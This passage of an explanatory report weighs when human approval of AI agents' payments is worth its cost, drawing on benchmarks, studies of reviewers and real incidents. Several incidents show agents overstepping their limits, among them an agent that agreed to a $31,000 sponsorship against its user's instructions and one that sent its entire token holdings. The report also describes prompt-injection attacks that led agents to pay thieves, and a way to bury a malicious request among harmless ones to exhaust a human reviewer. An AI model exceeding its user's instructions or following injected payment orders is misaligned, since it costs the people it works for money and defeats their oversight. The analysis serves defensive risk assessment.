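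These rates are per task, and a task involves several payments. In one of the published tasks, each of the 12 models made four purchases, and in another, two models made 13. If tasks averaged only four payments, the five models without a money error made about 1,600 payments, and the limit on their error rate falls to roughly 0.2 percent of payments.

The test also contained far more dishonesty than a normal market. GPT-6 Astra met 127 traps in its 80 tasks. To apply the results elsewhere, it helps to split p into parts. Let e be the chance that the agent makes a bad payment with nobody trying to trick it, d the share of payments in which somebody does try, and f the share of those attempts that succeed. When all three are small,

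p ≈ e + d·f.

The benchmark measures f quite well for the tricks it includes, but it can't measure d, because the researchers chose how many sellers would cheat. If a model falls for 10 percent of tricks, p from trickery is 0.01 percent when one payment in 1,000 involves a trick and 0.5 percent when one in 20 does. The break-even amount therefore differs fifty-fold for the same model.

Even f might not carry over to large payments. The budgets were tiny, and a thief will prepare far more carefully for a $20,000 order than a simulated seller does for a tenth of a cent. The agent may also be more or less careful when more money is at stake. Chen and colleagues report one scored run per model and task, so a repeat could change some of the close results. They work at BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the agents to the models. The company presumably gains if firms let agents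 spend more.

### Persuasion, shopkeeping and theft

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, AI customers ordered from AI businesses, some of which used psychological pressure or injected instructions. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the malicious businesses. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, resisted every attack. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over product quality. Accepting a mediocre first offer is strictly a bad payment, but it loses little money because most of what the customer spends still buys something useful.

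In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. Within about a month, the business's value fell from roughly $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to employees who asked. Much of the loss came from low prices rather than bad payments, but friendly customers could readily persuade the agent to give up money.

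In the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, the shop had newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The loss-making weeks largely stopped. Anthropic changed the models and the procedures together, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. A similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom ran up a deficit of more than $1,000 after reporters persuaded it to give its stock away. Office experiments like these tempt people to trick the agent, so d is far higher than in an ordinary shop.

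Criminals have also started to build websites that target agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for programming software. In text hidden from human visitors, the criminals told visiting agents that they needed a $3 developer license and explained how to pay for it. Zscaler also found ten code repositories from the same source that were linked to similar sites.

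Zscaler then sent an agent to the site in a sealed test environment. The agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, but no real money was involved. It paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. This 15 percent rate does not apply to agents in use, because firms do not use the 26 models equally.

The company writes that its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they took place in a sandbox. All the payments in the thief's digital wallet were larger than the site requested, so they may have come from earlier frauds. The wallet therefore shows no sign that an agent paid what this site asked, although the site also took cards, and those payments would not appear there. The site showed human visitors the same demand, so a person asked to approve the $3 might have agreed.

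Amit Banker, who directs security research at the company, told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 could be meant to stay within agents' usual spending limits and avoid raising suspicion. Such sums are also too small to justify human approval, since the example firm would lose money by reviewing $3 payments even if every one went to a thief. If 10,000 agents each made one $3 payment, the thief would have $30,000 and no single firm would have lost enough to notice.

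A second site imitated a platform for tracking cryptocurrency holdings and did not ask for money. None of the 26 models accepted it as genuine when the agent also had the real platform's address. Without that address, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test setup and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. So f depends on the information the agent has as well as on the model. An agent that pays only suppliers on a verified list has an easier task than one that searches the open web.

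### Losses outside tests

The largest sum in the cases described here was lost through an agent's mistake rather than theft. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an account on X and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, reports in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent got into the habit of sending a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens to people who begged for money. Then a software fault made its conversation unreadable, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent picked up the habit again from old transcripts but did not learn from them that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a man asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase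 and sent everything.

On paper, the mistaken gift was worth roughly $450,000 according to Pash, and $441,000 according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by an organization of mostly wealthy countries. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, published on a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many. The agent had received the tokens for free. Publicity from the mistake then brought in so many trading fees that its wallet soon held over $300,000, six times what Pash had put in.

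The other large transfer was a theft. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a wallet with Bankr, a service whose bot moves cryptocurrency on instructions posted to X. In May 2026 someone sent the wallet a membership token that enabled the wallet's full transfer functions, then used a disguised message to get Grok to issue a transfer instruction. Bankr's bot then sent the attacker 3 billion units of a token called DRB.

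Reported values for the crypto taken from the Grok-linked wallet range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* also gives a value of about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a summary written by AI, gives the full range, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000. Bankr says about 80 percent has been returned. A group of token holders disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had identified him.

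Bankr once had a defense against this. Its founder told BeInCrypto that an earlier version of the bot ignored replies from Grok, to stop one AI system from passing on instructions planted in another, and that programmers dropped the block when they rewrote the software. That change immediately raised the chance of a bad payment, even though neither system had become more or less capable. Pash likewise traces his loss to a 200-character limit on the name of a tool. A benchmark that tests only the model would not detect either fault.

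In the third case, an agent committed its user to a payment he could not make. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Star's *AI agents* (2026). While he slept, the agent negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland and, against Heyneman's original instructions, agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

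Requiring a person to approve each payment would not have prevented this, because the agent created the obligation through text messages alone. In the story that The Star reprinted, Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, suggested that a user could let an agent draft any number of emails but make it check before sending one. He told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. He also said that his company does not yet recommend using agents for shopping, advice that deserves some weight because it runs against his interest in selling agents.

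Smaller losses probably happen much more often and receive less attention. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that an assistant called Instinct cancelled a user's flight and incurred a $200 no-show fee for a restaurant booking. Such charges result from a booking or cancellation, so they may not appear in a record of the agent's purchases.

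The sums shrink considerably on a stricter count of what changed hands for good.

| Case | Reported amount | Stricter amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | $441,000 to $450,000 | about $40,000, the recipient's reported proceeds |
| Bankr and Grok | $150,000 to $200,000 | $30,000 to $40,000, the fifth still in dispute |
| Davos sponsorship | about $31,000 | about $4,600, which bought him entry |
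| Total | $622,000 to $681,000 | $75,000 to $85,000 |

The stricter total is about an eighth of the reported one. Neither is an estimate of what agents have lost worldwide. Both databases depend heavily on press coverage, and these three cases were easy to cover. Two happened in public on X and a blockchain, and the victim of the third spoke to a reporter. A company whose agent paid a false invoice has good reason not to disclose it, and a company whose agent paid the same supplier twice may not know it happened. Much larger losses could have gone unreported.

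Even with complete reporting, the incidents also can't give a rate without the total number of payments made by comparable agents. Three bad commitments would mean p = 0.03 percent if those agents had made 10,000 payments, and 0.00003 percent if they had made 10 million. It is also hard to define which agents are comparable, since few firms would give an agent a funded wallet and let strangers talk to it continuously.

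The incidents do show how large a bad payment can be compared with a normal one. Lobstar Wilde meant to send about $320 and sent about 1,400 times as much. The attacker who reached Grok's wallet asked for 3 billion tokens, more than a typical day's spending. Under the break-even rule, a person shouldn't check $320 gifts. But a rule that sent any transfer over $1,000 to a person would have paused both transfers and left the agents' usual small payments alone. Selective approval therefore covers small payments that become large by accident or theft, as well as the firm's planned large purchases.

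The $3 license fees are the opposite case, because the thief chose an amount below any sensible approval threshold. A firm that estimates p from its small payments will learn about small thefts but very little about thefts that empty an account.

### Fraud in payments that people approve

People lose money too, as one user in the Davos story pointed out in comparing agents to employees who make mistakes. The *2024 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives some idea of how much. It puts fraud at 0.031 percent of the value of card payments and 0.001 percent of the value of bank transfers in the first half of 2023. The rate for transfers is so low partly because businesses use them to move very large sums between accounts they know well.

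These figures are not directly comparable with p, the chance that a payment is bad before anyone reviews it, because they count only fraud that got past checks by banks and customers. If reviewers stop 90 percent of bad payments, the true p is ten times the recorded rate. For *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, PYMNTS and Bottomline, a company that sells payment software, surveyed 150 American finance executives. Among teams whose payment checks were at least somewhat automated, 65 percent reported stopping at least 90 percent of fraud attempts. The executives were rating their own departments, and they can't have counted frauds they never discovered.

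Official rates also leave out honest mistakes, which account for a good part of what agents get wrong. If a clerk pays an invoice twice, for example, nobody reports it as fraud.

Business email fraud more closely resembles the attacks that worry firms with purchasing agents. A thief poses as a supplier or an executive and asks an employee to send money to a new account. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 each. In most cases an employee looked at the request and approved it. The average loss is close to what the Bankr attacker took, and the annual total is more than 4,000 times the reported total for the three agent cases above.

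That comparison doesn't show that agents are safer than employees. Employees send far more money than agents do, and neither the complaints nor the agent incidents can give us an error rate, because nobody reports the payments made correctly. But the losses do show that human approval can't be treated as a safe baseline. A single good forgery could fool both the agent and the person reviewing its work.

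### A range for p

Ordinary fraud rates give a reasonable lower end for p, because an agent that pays by card or bank transfer faces the same thieves as everyone else and perhaps some new ones. For the upper end, the benchmark suggests that a careful model's own errors (e) affect at most about 0.2 percent of payments. Tricks succeed up to 0.8 percent of the time against the five careful models and 2.4 to 31.4 percent of the time against the other seven. No measurement of d is available, so the table uses an assumed rate of one attempted trick in 1 to 5 percent of purchases from unfamiliar sellers. The last column gives the break-even amount, calculated from the example firm's review cost, catch rate and share of losses.

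| Payment | Range for p | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat order from an approved supplier, careful model | 0.001% to 0.2% | $1,700 to $333,000 |
| Card purchase from a shop or unfamiliar seller, careful model | 0.03% to 0.3% | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| Purchase from an unfamiliar seller, error-prone model | 0.05% to 2% | $170 to $6,700 |

The ranges are wide, and the assumption about d matters most in the last row. An error-prone model probably also makes more mistakes of its own than the 0.2 percent assumed here, so 2 percent may be too low. The example firm's lower p of 0.05 percent fits within all three rows, but its higher p of 0.5 percent now looks plausible only for an error-prone model that buys from strangers.

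Two kinds of spending don't belong in the table. First, an agent swayed by a sales pitch toward a more expensive product may overpay slightly on a large share of its purchases. Its p could be tens of percent, but each bad payment loses so little that human review is rarely worth the cost. Second, agents like Lobstar Wilde and Bankr's bot can send everything they hold and take requests from anyone. Once an attacker finds a message that works, the next one will probably work too, so past payments are a poor guide to p.

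### How fast better models are lowering it

The trend is downward, but these tests give little basis for estimating how fast, because they used different tricks. In Microsoft's simulated market, every prompt injection worked on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra avoided all 127 traps it met.

The benchmark's only direct comparison of successive versions is between Claude Fable 5.1, which made money errors on four of 80 tasks, and 5.2, which made none. If the two versions were equally reliable, all four errors would occur in the same version by chance about one time in eight. The newer version also passed more adversarial tasks, 25 compared with 20.

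Differences between the models available today are much larger. In a single round of testing, the money-error rate ranged from zero to 35 percent. A firm can therefore reduce p more by replacing an error-prone model now than by waiting for the next version of a good one. Many firms won't switch where payments are tiny, because running the careful model costs more than the errors, so the average p across all agents could stay high long after the best models become reliable.

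Better models lower e and f but have no direct effect on d. If tricks become ten times as common while each becomes a tenth as likely to work, losses from trickery stay the same. A better model also may not prevent faults that arise outside the model, like those at Bankr and in Pash's software.

For the example firm's $20,000 payments, approval is profitable as long as p is above about one in 6,000. For a careful model's purchases from shops and unfamiliar sellers, even the low end of the range for p is above that level, so approval is still profitable. For its repeat orders from approved suppliers, p could be above or below that level, and whether approval is profitable may already depend on the catch rate and the real cost of a review.

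## What human approvers catch, and what approval costs

The example firm's clerk stops 60 percent of bad payments at $2 a review, but both numbers are assumptions. In studies of people reviewing AI agents' work, mostly in tasks other than payment, people caught from under 10 percent to about 76 percent of problems.

Part of the difficulty is that reviewers may not agree on what to stop. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. An AI model then labeled the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Turan compared their labels with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

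κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The three reviewers had a kappa of 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. All three were sets of instructions to a language model, so the score measures how much a stated attitude to risk changes the labels, not how often people disagree.

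But people can also disagree about which assumptions an agent should make. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium whose ticket prices changed daily. Of the three participants who noticed the changing prices, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

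Disagreement of this kind probably matters less for payments. Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because the truth eventually comes out, and a stolen payment or a duplicate charge is bad whoever reviews it. A clerk and her employer might disagree about whether a projector was worth $480, but a mistaken purchase usually loses only part of the price.

### How many bad actions people stop

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to payment approval. Its 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests were malicious. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had filled with raw invoice data. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked ordinary.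 Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

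Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar catch rate with a different task. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged answers that a web-browsing agent had produced, half of which were wrong. The reported accuracy implies they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54 percent, with each of the two displays tested. In an earlier round, one participant who used the agent to order food believed its log, which showed three items added to the cart, when the cart held only two.

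People catch far less when they expect routine requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 people through a research vendor to work with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured, and they had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in a low number, since it published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check.

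*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found an even lower rate. In the study, 303 people did ordinary work, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had secretly taken over. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack, and technical experts often did worse than others. Noticing a problem during a task is not quite the same as refusing a specific request. But the study covers the danger, mostly left out of the other tests, that a hijacked agent may also write the explanation the approver reads.

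The evidence on manipulation by sellers is harder to interpret. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people completed tasks on websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design. Each person did half the tasks alone and the other half while watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervising the agent improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows 10 improvements, four ties and two declines. People avoided harmful preselected options 33 percent of the time alone and 80 percent with the agent. For information hidden in places that people rarely check, the figures were 20 and 33 percent.

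The comparison is with people working alone, so it doesn't measure how much a supervisor adds to an agent. Operator had avoided several of the tricks by itself in an earlier phase. The interviews are more informative about approval. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected and never noticed the alternatives. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and realized they might be too small. An approver could therefore easily catch an agent that buys the wrong item but miss one that overlooks a cheaper product on the same page.

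Reviewers' expectations probably explain much of the gap between these catch rates. Hossain's volunteers had to judge every request, and half the requests were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. A payment clerk falls between the two groups. She knows her job is to look for bad payments, but if one payment in 200 is bad, she will rarely see one. She might also be more careful than a volunteer because her employer could blame her for a loss.

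None of these catch rates applies if the agent can supply the approval itself. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found this possible in some set-ups, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after many requests. Hossain and colleagues trace the idea to earlier research on complacency among people who supervise automation, and to a 2010 experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked familiar.

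In Anthropic's test, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge. Many of those rejections could reflect people's taste rather than errors in the plans, but the difference suggests that a clerk might consider one question about a whole purchase more carefully than ten about its steps.

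Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity and then tires. Past that capacity, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the system sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42 percent when it sent only the riskiest 64 percent. Sending more requests made the system less safe only because Turan assumed that fatigue works this way. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more requests, but their catch rate started at 17 percent rather than 100.

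A thief could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by burying one bad request among many harmless ones. In the same simulation, when the system sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions was enough to get a malicious one past the reviewer 40 percent of the time. When the system sent only 26 percent, the attack failed until the thief had added about 100 harmless actions. A seller who can trigger many small payment requests could try the same thing on a firm that has a person review every payment.

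### What a review costs

At the $50 an hour assumed for the example firm, Hossain's median decision times work out to 23 to 54 cents per decision. The reviews timed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues averaged nearly four minutes, or just over $3. Participants in those reviews could search the web, and many repeated the agent's work. The assumed $2 per review is therefore reasonable for a clerk who looks up a price or checks an order, but too high for one who only reads the request.

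These times leave out delay, which can cost more than the clerk's attention. At a 60 percent catch rate and p = 0.5%, reviewing a $20,000 payment prevents an average loss of $60. The review costs $2, so approval is profitable if the delay costs less than $58. At the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, that limit falls to $11.60. If the payment is for stock that would earn $100 a day, a clerk who answers within an hour costs the firm about $4 in lost earnings, and approval is profitable at either catch rate. If she answers the next day, approval loses money at both rates.

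Delay may also make the review worse. Some participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other work while the agent ran, but found its long record of text and screenshots tiresome when they came back. A clerk who returns to a purchase after several hours must either take time to work out what happened or approve it without knowing.

Wrong refusals may be the largest cost. In Hossain's study, volunteers with more informative displays refused more bad requests, but also more good ones. With every display, they refused bad requests between five and six times as often as good ones. If the firm's clerk performed like them at p = 0.5%, reviewing a $20,000 payment would save money only if a wrong refusal cost less than about $535 to $565, depending on the display. At p = 0.05%, the limit would be about $50. A more informative display would save the firm more when wrong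 refusals cost little, but it would barely change the limit.

The clerk would probably refuse fewer good payments than the volunteers did, because she would see fewer bad ones. The firm can also reduce the cost of a wrong refusal by letting her hold a payment and call the supplier. A $10 call is well below either limit. Losing a 2 percent discount on a $20,000 order costs $400, which is within the limit only at the higher error rate.

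### How often an agent should ask

A purchase may take many steps before any money moves, so an agent that asks for approval only at the end may have wasted most of them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) places checks to minimize the time the whole task takes. At each check, the person decides whether the work so far is correct. If it isn't, she goes through the steps since the last check to find the first mistake and tells the agent how to correct it. The agent then redoes the work from there.

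Suppose all steps are alike. Let u be the chance that the agent gets a step right, t₁ the time a check takes, t₂ the time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake, and t₃ the time to redo one step. If a person has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes n steps later, the expected remaining time is

E(i, n) = t₁ + uⁿ·W(i + n) + Σ uᵐ⁻¹·(1 − u)·[m·t₂ + (n − m + 1)·t₃ + W(i + m − 1)].

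Here m is the position of the first mistake, from 1 to n, and W(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end. The uⁿ term covers the case in which all n steps are right. The sum covers every possible position of the first mistake, including the time needed to find it and redo the later steps. The formula leaves out the time to explain the correction because that doesn't affect where the checks should go. Longer gaps between checks save checking time, but each mistake then takes longer to find and fix. An algorithm works backward from the last step to find the best gaps.

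In the simulated shopping task, the agent had an 87.5 percent chance of getting each of its eight steps right, so it would complete all eight without a mistake only 34 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average task time fell 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds with scheduled checks. Individual checks took 38 percent less time because people had fewer steps to consider. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late.

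The model accounts only for time and assumes that people recognize every mistake they check for. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step, which is true of filling a cart but often not of paying. A firm could use the model to decide when its clerk should review the choice of supplier or product, but it would still need a check right before any payment that is large or hard to reverse. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as an extension of their work.

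### Two review loads at the example firm

If every payment needs approval, the example firm's 10,000 monthly reviews take 400 hours and cost $2 each. That would occupy two and a half full-time clerks, each reviewing about 200 payments a day. Reviewing only the hundred $20,000 payments takes four hours a month, at about five reviews a day.

The table compares two assumptions about the catch rate. In the first, it is 60 percent whatever the load. The second uses the rates of Anthropic's testers, 17 percent for the light load and 5 percent for the heavy one. Those rates come from coding, so they only illustrate how fatigue could affect payment approval. The other assumptions, including p at 0.5 percent, are unchanged.

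| A person approves | Assumed catch rate | Losses stopped | Review cost | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no payment | none | $0 | $0 | $13,150 |
| every payment | 60% | $7,890 | $20,000 | $25,260 |
| only the $20,000 payments | 60% | $6,000 | $200 | $7,350 |
| every payment | 5% | $658 | $20,000 | $32,493 |
| only the $20,000 payments | 17% | $1,700 | $200 | $11,650 |

If reviewers' catch rate stays constant, the firm stops more losses by requiring human approval for every payment. If the rate falls as their workload grows, requiring approval for 1 percent of payments stops 2.6 times as much in losses as requiring it for all of them, so the firm would be safer with fewer approvals even if reviews were free.

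This doesn't require so steep a fall. The $20,000 payments account for 76 percent of the expected losses, so approving only those stops more whenever

catch rate under the heavy load / catch rate under the light load < 0.76.

If a clerk catches 60 percent of bad payments when she reviews five a day, her catch rate would only have to fall below 46 percent at two hundred a day for approval to become unprofitable.

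Low catch rates also weaken the case for selective approval, especially with careful agents. If approvers catch 17 percent of bad payments, requiring approval for a $20,000 payment is profitable only if more than about one in 1,700 (0.059 percent) is bad, compared with one in 6,000 at a 60 percent catch rate. An estimated 0.03 to 0.3 percent of a careful model's purchases from shops and unfamiliar sellers are bad, so approval might lose money at the low end. If 0.05 percent were bad, the firm would spend $200 a month on reviews to prevent $170 of losses.

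### Raising the catch rate

Defenders of human approval can reply that these low rates come from poorly presented requests and badly chosen reviews. Good evidence supports part of their point about presentation. Hossain's volunteers refused 50 percent more bad requests when they saw the exact details, the user's instructions and the log in addition to a short description. It is uncertain whether rearranging those facts to show the consequence helps further. After statistical adjustment, the estimated change in unsafe approvals ranged from a 19.7 percentage point reduction to a 3.8 point increase.

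Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed and tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with it than with the old display, which already contained the agent's full record, but they caught no more of them. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old display. Both studies therefore suggest that a firm gains most by giving approvers facts they lack, and that presenting facts they already have more neatly might only make them more confident. Li and colleagues found that security warnings also often increased people's trust in the agent, and that the effective ones interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

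The clearest benefit of batching, or reviewing several payments together, is a lower review cost per payment. A clerk who sees two identical charges side by side may also be more likely to notice the duplicate. At p = 0.5% and a 60 percent catch rate, a $2 review of a whole batch pays for itself once the batch is worth more than $667, which takes 34 payments of $20. The example firm's agent makes that many in under three hours. But if the clerk skims the list and catches only 20 percent, the batch must contain more than 100 payments to cover the cost of the review.

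Risk ranking sends the most suspicious payments to the clerk first. Suppose a score could flag 90 of the firm's 900 monthly $500 payments, and those 90 included half of the bad ones. One in 40 flagged payments would be bad, compared with one in 200 overall. At a 60 percent catch rate, reviewing the flagged payments would cost $180 a month and prevent $675 of losses, whereas reviewing all 900 would lose money. The clerk would also see bad payments more often, which could keep her alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when bad requests are rare, but they did not vary how often those requests appeared, so the effect on the catch rate is still a guess.

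A firm can measure its catch rate by planting fake bad payments, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a way to keep reviewers attentive. Adding ten fakes a month to the hundred $20,000 payments would raise monthly review costs by $20. After a year, the firm would have 120 results, enough to estimate a 60 percent catch rate to within about nine percentage points. The clerk would also see a bad payment about twice a week instead of once every two months. If 0.5 percent of the real payments are bad, she needs to catch only 2 percent of the bad ones to cover the $2 cost of each review. If 0.05 percent are bad, she needs to catch 20 percent, which is more than Anthropic's testers managed even at the start of a session.

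## Whether automatic checks make human approval unnecessary

If software blocks the obvious bad payments first, a clerk's review prevents only the losses from the remaining bad payments she catches. In the break-even rule, p becomes the chance that a payment is bad after passing the software's check, and q becomes the share of those bad payments she catches. Both could be much lower than they would be without the software.

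### How a fixed rule stops a payment

To move money, an agent must send a payment tool a structured request that names a payee and an amount. The firm's software can intercept that request before the tool acts on it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Agent Passport. The firm first issues a signed record of what the agent may do, for example pay three named suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. When the agent requests a payment, the software confirms that the record is still valid and compares the payee and amount with its limits. It then allows the payment, denies it or passes it to a person. If the checking service is down, the software denies the payment.

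The rules use only comparisons and list lookups, not an AI model, so the same request always gets the same answer. Persuading the agent does not change the list. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, so a firm would gain almost no speed by dropping the check to keep up with its rivals. When Uchibeke described the system in March 2026, the specification included an option to pass a payment to a person, but the software did not yet have it.

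*AESP* (2026) describes a similar design with eight checks in a fixed order. An agent can have several sets of limits, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so one carelessly written set can allow payments that the others would block. A person must authorize any change that widens the agent's permissions.

Rules that use purchase history are harder to run. Srivastava and Paul point out that software can safely refuse a payment when it lacks the payee list, but refusing every agent without a purchase history would turn away every new customer.

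### Attacks on a simulated bank

In 2026 Uchibeke's company held a public competition, with $6,500 in prizes, to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into making forbidden transfers. In *APort Vault* (2026), Uchibeke replayed the contestants' 4,371 attempts on 14 models from eight companies, with and without the automatic check.

Three of the bank's five levels allowed payments only to certain payees. At those levels, money went to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The totals differ partly because some models did not complete every run with the check. Among the 68,970 pairs of runs that used the same model and the same attack, money went to a forbidden payee in 105 runs without the check and in none with it.

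The check produced this result while allowing almost all transfers. It blocked 187 of the 25,640 transfers that agents requested, 148 of them because of the payee, and agents made payments in 25,370 runs.

A count of zero doesn't prove that the check never fails. The runs with the check came from 790 sessions, each one person's attempt at the bank. Replays of the same session are not independent (one session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments), so Uchibeke calculated the limit by session. As with a clean run of reviewed payments, 790 sessions without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate for attackers like these is no higher than about 3/790, or 0.38 percent per session. The true rate could be far lower.

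The test counted payments to payees who were not on the list, and the check refuses those payments, so only a software fault or a way around the check could have produced a result other than zero. The 140 forbidden payments are more useful to a firm, because they show how often the models broke the rule without the check, which was in about 0.18 percent of runs. Five of the 14 models never broke it, so for them the check prevented nothing in this test. Uchibeke says that people competing for $6,500 don't represent the most determined thieves.

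The test used a simulated bank with one payment tool, and whoever wrote the bank's rules knew exactly which payees to allow. A real firm's list will have gaps and outdated entries. Every request came from an attacker, so the test can't show how often the check would refuse an ordinary customer's payment. Uchibeke also didn't judge whether the payments to allowed payees were legitimate, and some might not have been. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check and ran the test alone, but has published the data so others can recalculate the results.

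The real losses give some independent support for automatic checks. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a spending cap or a payee list could have flagged both Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift and the transfer from Grok's wallet. These checks would have needed only the amount and the recipient, not the agent's reason for paying. For Lobstar Wilde, a cap is more practical than a payee list because the agent regularly gave money to strangers.

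### What the rules miss

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends using fixed rules for questions such as whether a payee is on a list, and escalating judgments about meaning to a human. Catching several kinds of bad payment requires such judgments.

An approved seller can still deliver poor goods. In the simulated business in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 53.4 percent of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers paid for defective batches, and short deliveries accounted for the next largest share. A list of approved payees would not have helped unless someone had already removed the supplier. A person who approved the payment before delivery would have seen nothing wrong either, so the firm would do better to inspect the goods before it pays.

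A real supplier can send a false invoice. Firms have long dealt with this by matching each invoice against the purchase order and the record of goods received, and software can do the matching. However, Zanolini (2026) points out in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that such checks test only whether a payment is consistent with the request and the records. If a dishonest employee orders forty projectors that nobody needs, all the records will agree, but a manager who knows the office might still stop the order.

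An agent's own mistakes can be equally hard to detect with a rule. In *Bank-World*, agents took double fees in 27 of 32 attempts. A rule that checked for repeated charges would have missed them because each fee appeared only once as a charge.

The list does not distinguish a good new supplier from a thief, so the firm can refuse both, accept both or ask a person. Asking is more worthwhile for a new supplier than for a repeat payment, because one decision covers everything the agent later pays that supplier. At the example firm, a single $500 payment is below the $667 break-even amount, but two such payments to the same fake supplier total $1,000, which is above it.

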